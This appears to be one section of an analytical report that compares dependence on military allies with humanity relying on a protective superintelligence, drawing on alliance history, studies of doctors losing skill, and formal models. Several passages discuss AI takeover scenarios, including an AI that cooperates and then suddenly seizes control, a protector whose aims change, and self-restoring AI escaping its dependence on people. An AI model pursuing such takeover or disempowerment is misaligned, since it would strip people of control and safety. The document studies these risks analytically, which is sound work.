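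Ukraine had 19 months of warning if we count from the first suspension in March 2025, and almost none if we count from the threat that CNN reported. Nineteen months is still far less time than Europe needs to rearm. Even if Europe had started in March 2025 and finished at the start of 2030, Ukraine would have been exposed for more than three years after October 2026.

### What speeds up rearmament, and what delays it

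The best evidence of quick rearmament comes from purchases of weapons already in production. Poland signed a contract for 180 South Korean K2 tanks in August 2022, and the first ten arrived that December. South Korea could deliver so quickly because it was still building the tank for its own army, partly because of the industry Park had started. German factories are also still making tanks, but much more slowly. After the French embargo of 1967, Israel turned to the United States, and its first Phantom fighters arrived in September 1969.

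Money and surviving industry shorten rebuild time, as Lanoszka's argument about free riding implies. Europe multiplied its shell production within three years because it already had shell factories and people who could run them. South Korea had neither in 1971 and took most of the decade to reach a similar point.

A country that no longer trusts its guarantor may still depend on it for weapons. Foreign suppliers also help less when many countries are rearming at the same time. Every country that wants Patriot missiles is waiting for the same few factories, and so is the US Army. NATO expected Europe's first Patriot missile plant to open in Germany in September 2026 and begin deliveries in early 2027 at the earliest, almost three years after several European countries placed a joint order.

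A state can buy satellites from a foreign supplier, but it still needs analysts who can interpret the images and officers who will act on them. It also can't buy 15 years of command experience. A rich country can build this expertise faster by hiring foreign instructors or practicing with allies, but extra money speeds this up much less than it speeds up the supply of shells.

### Warning time compared with rebuild time

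| Case | Warning time | Rebuild time |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea from 1970 | About 6 years, if all American forces had left by 1976 | About 8 years for basic weapons; over 15 for a modern tank |
| Israel from June 1967 | Days | About 2 years with American fighters; about 8 to put its own more powerful fighter into service |
| Afghanistan from February 2020 | 17 months | 5 to 10 years, by its army chief's estimate |
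| Europe from March 2025 | About 4 years, if Russia is ready by 2029 | Up to 6 years for most functions; 6 to 11 for missile defense |
| Ukraine's missile warnings from March 2025 | 19 months | At least 5 years |

The European row is the least certain. Germany's top general has warned that Russia may be able to attack NATO by 2029. Dutch intelligence services thought that, once the war in Ukraine ended, Russia might need less than a year to prepare a limited operation meant to divide the alliance rather than defeat it. Estonia's foreign intelligence service saw no Russian intention to attack a NATO member in 2026. Europe's warning time therefore depends partly on how long Ukraine keeps the Russian army busy. The count starts in March 2025, but the rebuild times come from the survey of experts in February 2026, when 11 months had already passed.

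In every row of the table, at least some part of the defense takes longer to rebuild than the warning time allows. But the table covers cases in which a guarantor or supplier caused alarm, so it probably exaggerates how often this problem arises. Finland, for example, reversed its cuts so quickly after 2014 that few people remember the episode as a crisis.

A state that takes a long time to rebuild won't necessarily lose a war, either. Of these governments, only Afghanistan's fell. Israel won the Six-Day War with the aircraft it already had, South Korea kept most of its American protection, and Ukraine got its warnings back within about a week. An enemy may be unable or unwilling to attack while a state is exposed.

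The premise is strongest when the guarantor suddenly stops helping, an enemy is ready to attack, and the state lacks an enabling function or an experienced officer corps. It is weakest when the guarantor leaves over several years and the state mainly needs equipment that someone is already producing. Europe is between these cases, because it could probably restore its shell stocks before Russia was ready for a large war, but not its missile defenses.

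Building factories and training soldiers takes time, and governments make it more likely that they will rearm too late by delaying the start. Germany changed its borrowing rules in three weeks, but that was more than eight years after Trump first won the presidency while questioning NATO. The South Korean government spent about four years hoping for American aid before it introduced its defense tax. Ghani's government in Afghanistan had 17 months to prepare and let nearly all of them pass. Governments wait partly because false alarms are common and rearming is expensive. South Korea prepared for a complete American withdrawal that never came, and it would have saved a great deal of money by waiting until it was certain.

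## The case for treating alliances as a precedent for a protective superintelligence

States that had to rebuild their defenses quickly, such as West Germany and Poland, could usually get weapons from a country that had maintained its own defenses. Humanity could be worse off in this respect if it left its defense to a superintelligence and the protection ended. It would have no foreign suppliers or instructors to turn to, because people everywhere would probably have let the same skills lapse.

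In its strongest form, the premise about humanity assumes that the AI is competent and well-meaning, that people are right to trust it, and that each decision to rely on it is sensible. The danger is that if the AI failed, people could no longer do for themselves what it had been doing for them.

### Proposals for a protective AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The agency could be a world government or a superintelligent machine, and it could end arms races, which persist because no one can make the rivals stop. Bostrom also warned that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it.

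In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that humanity consider building an "AI nanny", an AI somewhat more intelligent than people that controlled robots and a worldwide surveillance system. It would hold back more powerful AI and other dangerous technologies until people understood them better, and meanwhile work to end disease and scarcity. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

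The physicist Max Tegmark described two more versions in *Life 3.0* (2017). A "protector god" looks after human happiness but intervenes so discreetly that many people doubt it exists. A "gatekeeper" interferes as little as it can while preventing anyone from building another superintelligence.

All of these AIs have counterparts among alliance guarantors. The gatekeeper would forbid people to build an independent alternative, much as the United States made South Korea give up its reprocessing plant. Under the protector god, people could be like citizens who believe their country has no enemies, when in fact its guarantor is deterring them. Goertzel's nanny would leave on a set date, but another AI would take over, so people would not regain the ability to defend themselves.

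### Enfeeblement and gradual disempowerment

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the loss of humanity's ability to run its own affairs "enfeeblement". In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that civilization has survived only because each generation taught the next what it knew, which has taken roughly a trillion person-years of teaching and learning. Once machines can store and use that knowledge, people have less reason to teach and learn it. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) quotes Russell's image of people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". An army that closes its training schools runs the same risk on a smaller scale.

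Losing a skill can also make people rely on AI more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how someone who leaves financial or career decisions to an AI may lose both the practical skill and the ability to recognize bad advice. That person then depends on the AI more and practices even less, though each step can be reasonable by itself.

A benevolent AI would not necessarily prevent this dependence. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an artificial general intelligence (an AI able to do a wide range of human tasks) that acts in humanity's best interests. People who insisted on making their own decisions would get worse results, so they would have little reason to insist. Krook compares their position to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't manage alone. Their reasoning is close to that of the small ally that contributes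 nothing in Olson and Zeckhauser's model.

People could lose influence as well as skill. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI filled those roles, this reason would weaken, even if every AI did what its users asked and none sought power. The paper's example is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources and so can be less responsive to its citizens. A government with an automated army would also have no soldiers who might refuse an order.

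A country in an alliance can have bargaining power, as West Germany did when it gave up the nuclear option. People whose work nobody needed would have less to offer. But gradual disempowerment is a broader worry than the one drawn from alliances, because it doesn't depend on a single protector or on the protection ending.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a path to permanent disempowerment in which important decisions pass to AI, people's real influence erodes, and then the realistic means of restoring it disappear. They stress that delegation alone doesn't prove the later steps will follow. People could keep the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions able to change the arrangement. These would preserve humanity's ability to govern itself, roughly as reservists and training schools preserve a state's ability to defend itself.

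### From states to humanity

None of these authors appears to use dependent allies as a model for humanity. Kulveit and colleagues use oil states, and Krook uses guardianship. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the history of nuclear deterrence to AI, but its subject is rival states that threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. The premise about humanity is therefore an inference from combining the literature on alliances with the literature on AI.

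The tendency to reduce effort is the part of the alliance precedent that applies most easily to a protective superintelligence. Allies tend to cut back on their own defense when they trust their guarantor and feel safe, and a successful protective superintelligence would create both conditions. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar effect, "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and individuals stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which may be well before it can.

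How far effort would fall is less certain. Among states with democratic allies, the reduction was only moderate. In its purest form, Olson and Zeckhauser's model implies that effort would stop completely, and its assumptions fit a superintelligence better than they fit the United States. But the model predicted far more free riding in NATO than occurred, so it's a weak basis for predicting that people would stop trying altogether.

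Europe's worst military shortages were in enabling functions, such as intelligence and command. In a society that relied on a superintelligence, the equivalent would be a shortage of people who could do the planning, monitoring and coordination that let specialists work together. A city might still have electricians who could repair a cable, but no one who knew how to balance the whole grid.

Aviation offers some evidence for this. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites research in which airline pilots retained their manual skills well but lost more of the mental skills that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of the aircraft's situation. Europe is an imperfect parallel because it had never built some of the defense functions it lacked. People already run their own power grids and hospitals, so if they came to rely on a superintelligence for these, they would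 be losing abilities they once had.

Alliances are a weaker precedent for a loss of willingness, because the evidence that a guarantor's troops make people less willing to fight is weak. Rousse thinks the worst form of enfeeblement would be losing the capacity to care, which he treats as a set of skills that need practice, including noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing to it without certainty, and coordinating with others through requests and promises. An AI that always chose the best option would give people few occasions to practice these skills. People who still knew how to run a power grid might then see no point in taking it over from the AI. Rousse supports this with philosophical argument and examples, not measurements.

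The history of alliances also suggests that a dependent humanity might react late, as President Ghani did after overestimating what his army could do alone. If people lost the ability to judge an AI's work, as Grey and Segerie fear, they might miss the first signs of failure and start rebuilding even later.

### Skill loss among doctors

The most direct test of whether people lose skills by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the researchers could compare examinations done without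 AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 6-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

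Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it, but the study can't establish this. Patients weren't randomly assigned to the periods before and after the AI was introduced. Poland also suspended its screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics accept more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start saw the largest drops, which could partly be a return to normal after a few unusually good months. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

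A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The trial counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

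| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither Norwegian group had changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The trial could have missed a small decline, particularly because some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in timing might explain the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI.

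*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI only in the Polish study. Neither colonoscopy study lasted long enough to show the effects of decades of reliance, and all the doctors had learned the skill before the AI arrived. Students are a better guide to what might happen to people who learn with AI from the start. Park and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and others in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17 percent lower on exams without it than a comparison group did. A version that gave hints instead of answers caused no such drop.

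### The enrichment-paradox model

Park and colleagues try to work out where this kind of loss could lead. Let H be people's skill, from 0 to 1, D the share of tasks they delegate to AI, and K the AI's capability. Skill changes over time as follows:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, at rate α. It needs practice, so it stops when people delegate everything (D = 1), and it is slow when they have little skill to build on. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets them relearn from nothing. The second part is forgetting, at rate β, which speeds up as people delegate more. Delegation follows its own equation:

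dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate too. The constants γ and δ set the strength of these two effects.

When K is below 1, a society can settle into either full skill with no delegation or no skill with complete delegation. In simulations of 100 people, average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. Park and colleagues call this the enrichment paradox, because a better AI leaves people less capable.

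They then simulated a rule that people must do some of their tasks without AI, with K at 0.90.

| Tasks done without AI under the rule | Average skill (1 = full) |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

In the simulation, the 20 percent rule left skill 92 percent higher than without the rule, but still at less than a third of its full level. This doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that the rule preserves the majority of human capability. Keeping more than half of full skill required a 40 percent rule. Average skill also rose, from 0.127 to 0.346, when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, because people had to practice.

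These figures come from a model. Only the loss of skill was measured, and Park and colleagues used it to set the forgetting rate. For colonoscopy, they chose β = 0.02 a week to match the one Polish result, a relative fall of 21 percent over 12 weeks. That result can't also serve as a test of the model. They acknowledge that the sudden collapse near K = 0.85 is a hypothesis derived from the equations.

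Their claim that the dependent state is almost impossible to leave warrants even more caution. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. In their equation, if the AI disappears and D falls to 0, skill climbs from 0 to one-half in about 4.6/α. Fitting the model to national mathematics scores gave α = 0.013, apparently per year, so the recovery would take about 350 years. But the same scores gave a forgetting rate of 0.004, which implies that ten years of complete delegation would erase only about 4 percent of a skill. A rapid collapse followed by a recovery lasting centuries seems to require a fast forgetting rate from one setting and a slow learning rate from another.

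The model's predictions are bleaker for a society that still has its AI. A superintelligence would put K above 1, where delegating is always worthwhile, and complete dependence is then the only stable state unless something limits delegation. A practice rule could preserve some skill by capping D however capable the AI is, but people would have to follow it even though the AI could do every task they practiced better than they could. Israel gave in to a much smaller temptation when it stopped making some of its own bombs.

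## Where the comparison with a superintelligent protector fails

Most of the ways a superintelligence would differ from the United States or the Roman Empire don't affect whether people would lose the ability to look after themselves. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a system of relations that holds in different settings, whether or not the things in them are alike. An objection to the comparison must therefore rest on a relation that held between guarantors and their allies but would not hold between an AI and humanity.

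Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, argues that a good analogy must state a clear relationship that could also hold elsewhere. To illustrate this test, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* notes that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. We can judge that guess by checking whether each assumption in the proof for rectangles has a counterpart in three dimensions, ignoring differences that play no part in the proof.

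The argument about protected states rests on a causal chain instead of a proof. States that trust a guarantee put less effort into their own defense, years of low effort destroy their capacity to defend themselves, guarantors sometimes fail, and rebuilding then takes longer than the warning time allows. A difference between states and AI matters if it weakens or strengthens one of these links.

### Differences that weaken the warning

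When guarantors have stopped helping, it has mostly been for reasons of their own. Congress cut aid to South Vietnam when American voters were tired of the war, and the East India Company stayed neutral in 1795 while the Marathas defeated the Nizam. An AI that fully shared humanity's aims would face no elections or budget fights and have no rival interests. The premise that guarantors fail or leave is therefore weaker for such an AI, which is probably the best reason to think it would be a safer protector than a state.

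This difference helps only if the AI answers to humanity as a whole. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect whoever first builds a superintelligence to keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. If a government did this, people in other countries would depend on that government's elections and budgets much as allies do now, and the history of alliances would apply to them almost directly.

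Free riding requires someone else to pay, and humanity as a whole has no partner to exploit. This weakens the premise that trusted protection lowers effort, because it removes one cause of low effort. Little Atlantis stops buying defense partly because it ignores what its forces are worth to Big Atlantis. If humanity could decide as one, it would count the full value of its own reserve of skill. But effort would probably still fall. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, a government cuts its own defense because free protection has the same effect as extra income, whoever provides it.

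Free riding could also return among people. Suppose a thousand equally rich cities share a power grid run by AI, and a crew that could restart it by hand would cost $10 million a year. The crew would save the cities $1 billion a year in expected losses, or $1 million each. Together the cities should pay for the crew, but no city gains enough to justify paying for it alone.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find a similar problem in an evolutionary model of people and AI systems. Checking which systems really help people takes effort, but people who do no checking benefit too. When everyone shares the benefits equally, natural selection in the model favors those who leave the checking to others.

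Some threats, such as a weapon designed by another superintelligence, may exceed any defense people could mount on their own. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, records five speakers who argued that advanced AI could solve existential threats to humanity, partly because it could help with problems beyond current human capability. People would lose no useful skill by relying on an AI against such threats, because they never had the capacity to stop them. This weakens the premise that low effort destroys capacity. Luxembourg was in a similar position during the Cold War, since its army could never have stopped a Soviet invasion however hard it trained.

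Whether the comparison fails depends on the threat. An AI that could stop an engineered plague might also run the hospitals and the water supply, which people now run themselves and would still need if the AI failed.

### Differences that strengthen the warning

Poland could buy tanks from South Korea, but if everyone on Earth relied on the same AI, there would be no outside supplier, and people would have to retrain one another from whatever knowledge had survived. This strengthens the premise that rebuilding would take longer than the warning time allows.

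People might keep older, weaker AI systems in reserve as a substitute for an outside supplier, but a backup that ran on the same chips or software as the main system could fail at the same time. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that institutions that depend on the same models or infrastructure may fail together.

The gap in ability would also be much wider than the gap between allies. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the power of a country that had sole control of superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors' power over the Aztecs. Human effort might look pointless beside such an AI, which strengthens the premise that trusted protection lowers effort. Even the smallest NATO allies kept spending something on defense, and American governments pressed them to spend more because their troops were useful. A superintelligence might have no use for human help and so no reason to ask for it. People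 keep up some skills at which machines beat them, such as chess, because they enjoy them, but few would keep up essential work such as sewage treatment for that reason.

Dependence on an AI could last for generations, which strengthens the premise that low effort destroys capacity. Suppose people qualify for a job at 25 and retire at 65. After 40 years of complete reliance, nobody still working would have learned the job without AI. Grey and Segerie think a society could eventually dismantle so much of what it needs to function without AI that it would find it practically impossible to reverse course, even if the danger had become obvious. History offers little evidence on such long periods. Roman rule in Britain lasted for more than 350 years and British protection of Hyderabad for about 150, but neither case clearly shows how much fighting skill people lost.

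An AI could also fail without warning. The Afghan government had 17 months between the Doha agreement and its fall, but software can stop in a second. With a warning time of zero, the exposed period R + d − W becomes R + d, the full rebuild time plus any delay in starting. Afghan and South Vietnamese leaders told themselves that the Americans were about to come back, but nobody could believe that of an AI that had broken down completely, so the delay might be short. The delay would be longer if the AI kept running and its work slowly got worse.

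Finally, the protector could become the attacker. Amadori and colleagues also describe an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence. In one version, the AI cooperates at first and then suddenly takes over. This possibility strengthens the premise that guarantors fail, and the failure would be much worse than losing an ally. A country whose guarantor leaves may still have years before anyone attacks it, but a superintelligence that turned on the people it protected would end its protection and attack at the same moment.

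### A loyal protector that breaks down

How closely humanity would resemble a protected state depends on how the protection ended. Suppose a fault stops a perfectly loyal AI for ten years. Human skills would be valuable then because nobody would be trying to prevent people from using them. The outcome would depend on how quickly people could take over the AI's work.

The closest historical case is Najibullah's Afghanistan, whose patron, the Soviet Union, was collapsing when it stopped its deliveries. Roman Britain is partly similar, because Rome lost the island amid civil wars and invasions and never clearly decided to give it up. Ukraine's missed missile warnings in October 2026 would also fit if American officials were right to blame technical problems.

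A loyal AI, however, would behave very differently from these guarantors before it failed. Rome kept weapons from civilians, and the United States made South Korea give up its reprocessing plant, because both wanted control. A loyal AI would have no such motive. It would know that it might break down, so it would urge people to practice defending themselves and tell them honestly how ready they were, which American officers often failed to do for the Afghan army. If people listened, this would weaken the premise that reliance destroys capacity. But an AI that only did as people wished would let them stop practicing when they found it tedious.

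Lo and Zhao's model suggests how much independence might survive. In a separate part of the model, staying independent of AI costs people a fraction *c* of their offspring in normal times. AI fails with probability *p* in each human generation, and when it does, only the independent have any offspring. If a share *f* of people stay independent, the population's long-run growth rate is

p·ln[f(1 − c)] + (1 − p)·ln(1 − c·f)

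Setting the derivative to zero gives f = p/c, with an upper limit of 1. For c = 0.3, one of Lo and Zhao's own values, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of failure per generation | Share who stay independent | Size of the next generation after a failure, as % of the current one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 70% |
| 10% | 33% | 23% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.33% | 0.23% |

In the model, a more reliable AI fails less often but does more damage when it fails, because fewer people are prepared. The model exaggerates the damage by assuming that nobody who depends on AI has children after a failure. It also relies on natural selection over many generations, while a parliament could pay for training next year. Even without these assumptions, a society has a reason to prepare less for a failure that it thinks is less likely.

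The model also gives some support to people who are unworried about dependence. The low shares in the table maximize long-run growth, so relying heavily on a very reliable AI could be a reasonable gamble. Whether people should accept it depends on how they weigh a small chance of an enormous loss against a lasting improvement in their lives.

### A robust protector that changes its aims

Even if the AI never breaks down, its aims may change, and it might lose interest in protecting people. South Vietnam and Ghani's Afghanistan are the best precedents for this, because in both cases the patron could have continued its support and chose not to.

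If the AI turned against people, the closest parallel would be Athens' allies, who joined an alliance against Persia and ended up fighting Athens. Hyderabad is a milder example, since the East India Company gradually took the Nizam's land and money but left him on his throne. The dispute over Greenland is milder still, because the United States threatened Denmark with tariffs and then backed down.

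An independent defense seems unlikely to help much against a hostile protector. Thasos and Samos still had their own fleets when they rebelled, and Athens beat them both. The gap in power between a superintelligence and people would be far wider than the one between Athens and its allies, and engineers who could run a power grid by hand would be of little use if the AI tried to stop them.

People would have more influence over an AI that still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the cruelest past governments and economies relied on people, so they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A society run by AI might survive without meeting those needs.

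In the main part of Lo and Zhao's model, an AI could stay helpful because it needs people to restore it after a failure. AI systems of the same type share software and computers, so one fault can disable them all, and people then decide which to restore. If people favor the systems that have helped them, being helpful improves an AI's chance of being restored, although it uses up the AI's resources at other times. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a shared failure in each AI generation, and being helpful slows an AI's own replication by 10 percent. If people always recognize which systems have helped them, and the AI can't restore itself, natural selection favors a mixture in which half of what the AI does is helpful. As the AI becomes better at restoring itself, that share shrinks and eventually reaches zero.

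If the AI can't restore itself at all, it is also harmed when the human population declines. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, this prevents it from driving humanity to extinction. An AI that needs human repair is therefore more likely to fail people by accident but has more reason to remain useful to them. Making it more robust reduces the danger in the first thought experiment but may increase it in the second.

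These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of their parameters and found that natural selection produced enough helpful behavior for human survival in only 2.4 percent of them. When they made four assumptions more favorable, the figure rose to 99.7 percent. They chose the parameter ranges as illustrations, so neither figure estimates humanity's chances.

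People also need independence to enforce rules on an AI that changes. Lo and Zhao assume that people can restrict misbehaving systems only in proportion to their independence from AI. In one of their examples, the restrictions work only if more than 40 percent of people stay independent, even when people judge the AI's behavior perfectly. The formula f = p/c implies that natural selection would preserve that much independence only if the AI failed in more than 12 percent of human generations.

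Much of the historical record does not bear on either thought experiment. Switzerland, and Finland before 2023, had no guarantor to lose. American protection of Europe has weakened but not ended, so we can learn from Europe's shortages how forces decline under a guarantor, but much less about what happens after the protection ends. The statistical studies of allied budgets have the same limitation.

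These cases also don't show how likely an AI is to break down or change its aims. Afghanistan is useful evidence about what happens when an army suddenly loses support it needs, whatever the reason. But American politics caused that withdrawal, and we can't use the frequency of such decisions to estimate how often an AI would fail.

### How much an analogy can prove

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Critics object that AI is software with many uses, while a nuclear weapon is a physical object with a narrow one. Hatz replies that many lessons don't require the two to be similar. The failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, is a warning against schemes that lock in one country's advantage, whatever the technology. The decline of armies in countries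 that rely on an ally for protection could be a warning of the same kind.

Hatz also reports two limits on these arguments. We can't rerun history to see what would otherwise have happened, and the nuclear age has happened only once. The second limit matters less for alliances, because there have been hundreds of them. But there has never been a protective superintelligence, so we have no example of what we want to predict.

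The choice of comparison can also mislead. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* surveys 55 analogies for AI and warns that several are always possible and that any of them may miss a key trait. People who compare a protective AI to electricity, one of the analogies surveyed, will want a backup, while those who think of it as an ally will worry about its loyalty. The alliance comparison allows for both concerns, but it encourages us to imagine that an AI would have a government's motives.

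Defenders of the comparison can reply that they aren't making a forecast. They only need to show that those who trust a stronger protector tend to let their own abilities decline, and that this is worth checking before humanity relies on an AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recognizes this more modest use, in which an analogy gives a reason to investigate an idea without assigning it a probability.

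In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out several similarities between Earth and the other planets and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they had living creatures too. Susan Stebbing later found this argument suggestive because it claimed so little, but John Stuart Mill apparently rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. We know even less about superintelligence, so the comparison with alliances is open to the same objection, even if its conclusion is as modest as Reid's.

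The defenders' reply works for the premise that protection weakens self-defense. People who feel safe have less reason to practice defending themselves, and unused skills tend to fade, whether the protector is a state or a machine. The reply doesn't work for the premise that guarantors fail, because an aligned AI would lack the usual causes of those failures. Only research on AI systems can show how reliable they are. A tendency also isn't enough to determine how large a reserve of human skill to keep, since that depends on the likelihood of failure and the cost of the reserve.

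Even a weak analogy can suggest a useful test. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 things that lightning had in common with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Since pointed metal attracted the fluid, he thought it might attract lightning too, and he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." A power company that relied on AI could run a similar experiment by switching the AI off, with engineers standing by, and timing how long its staff took to restore normal service. That would give a first measurement of R for one important skill, and repeating the experiment every year would show whether R was growing.
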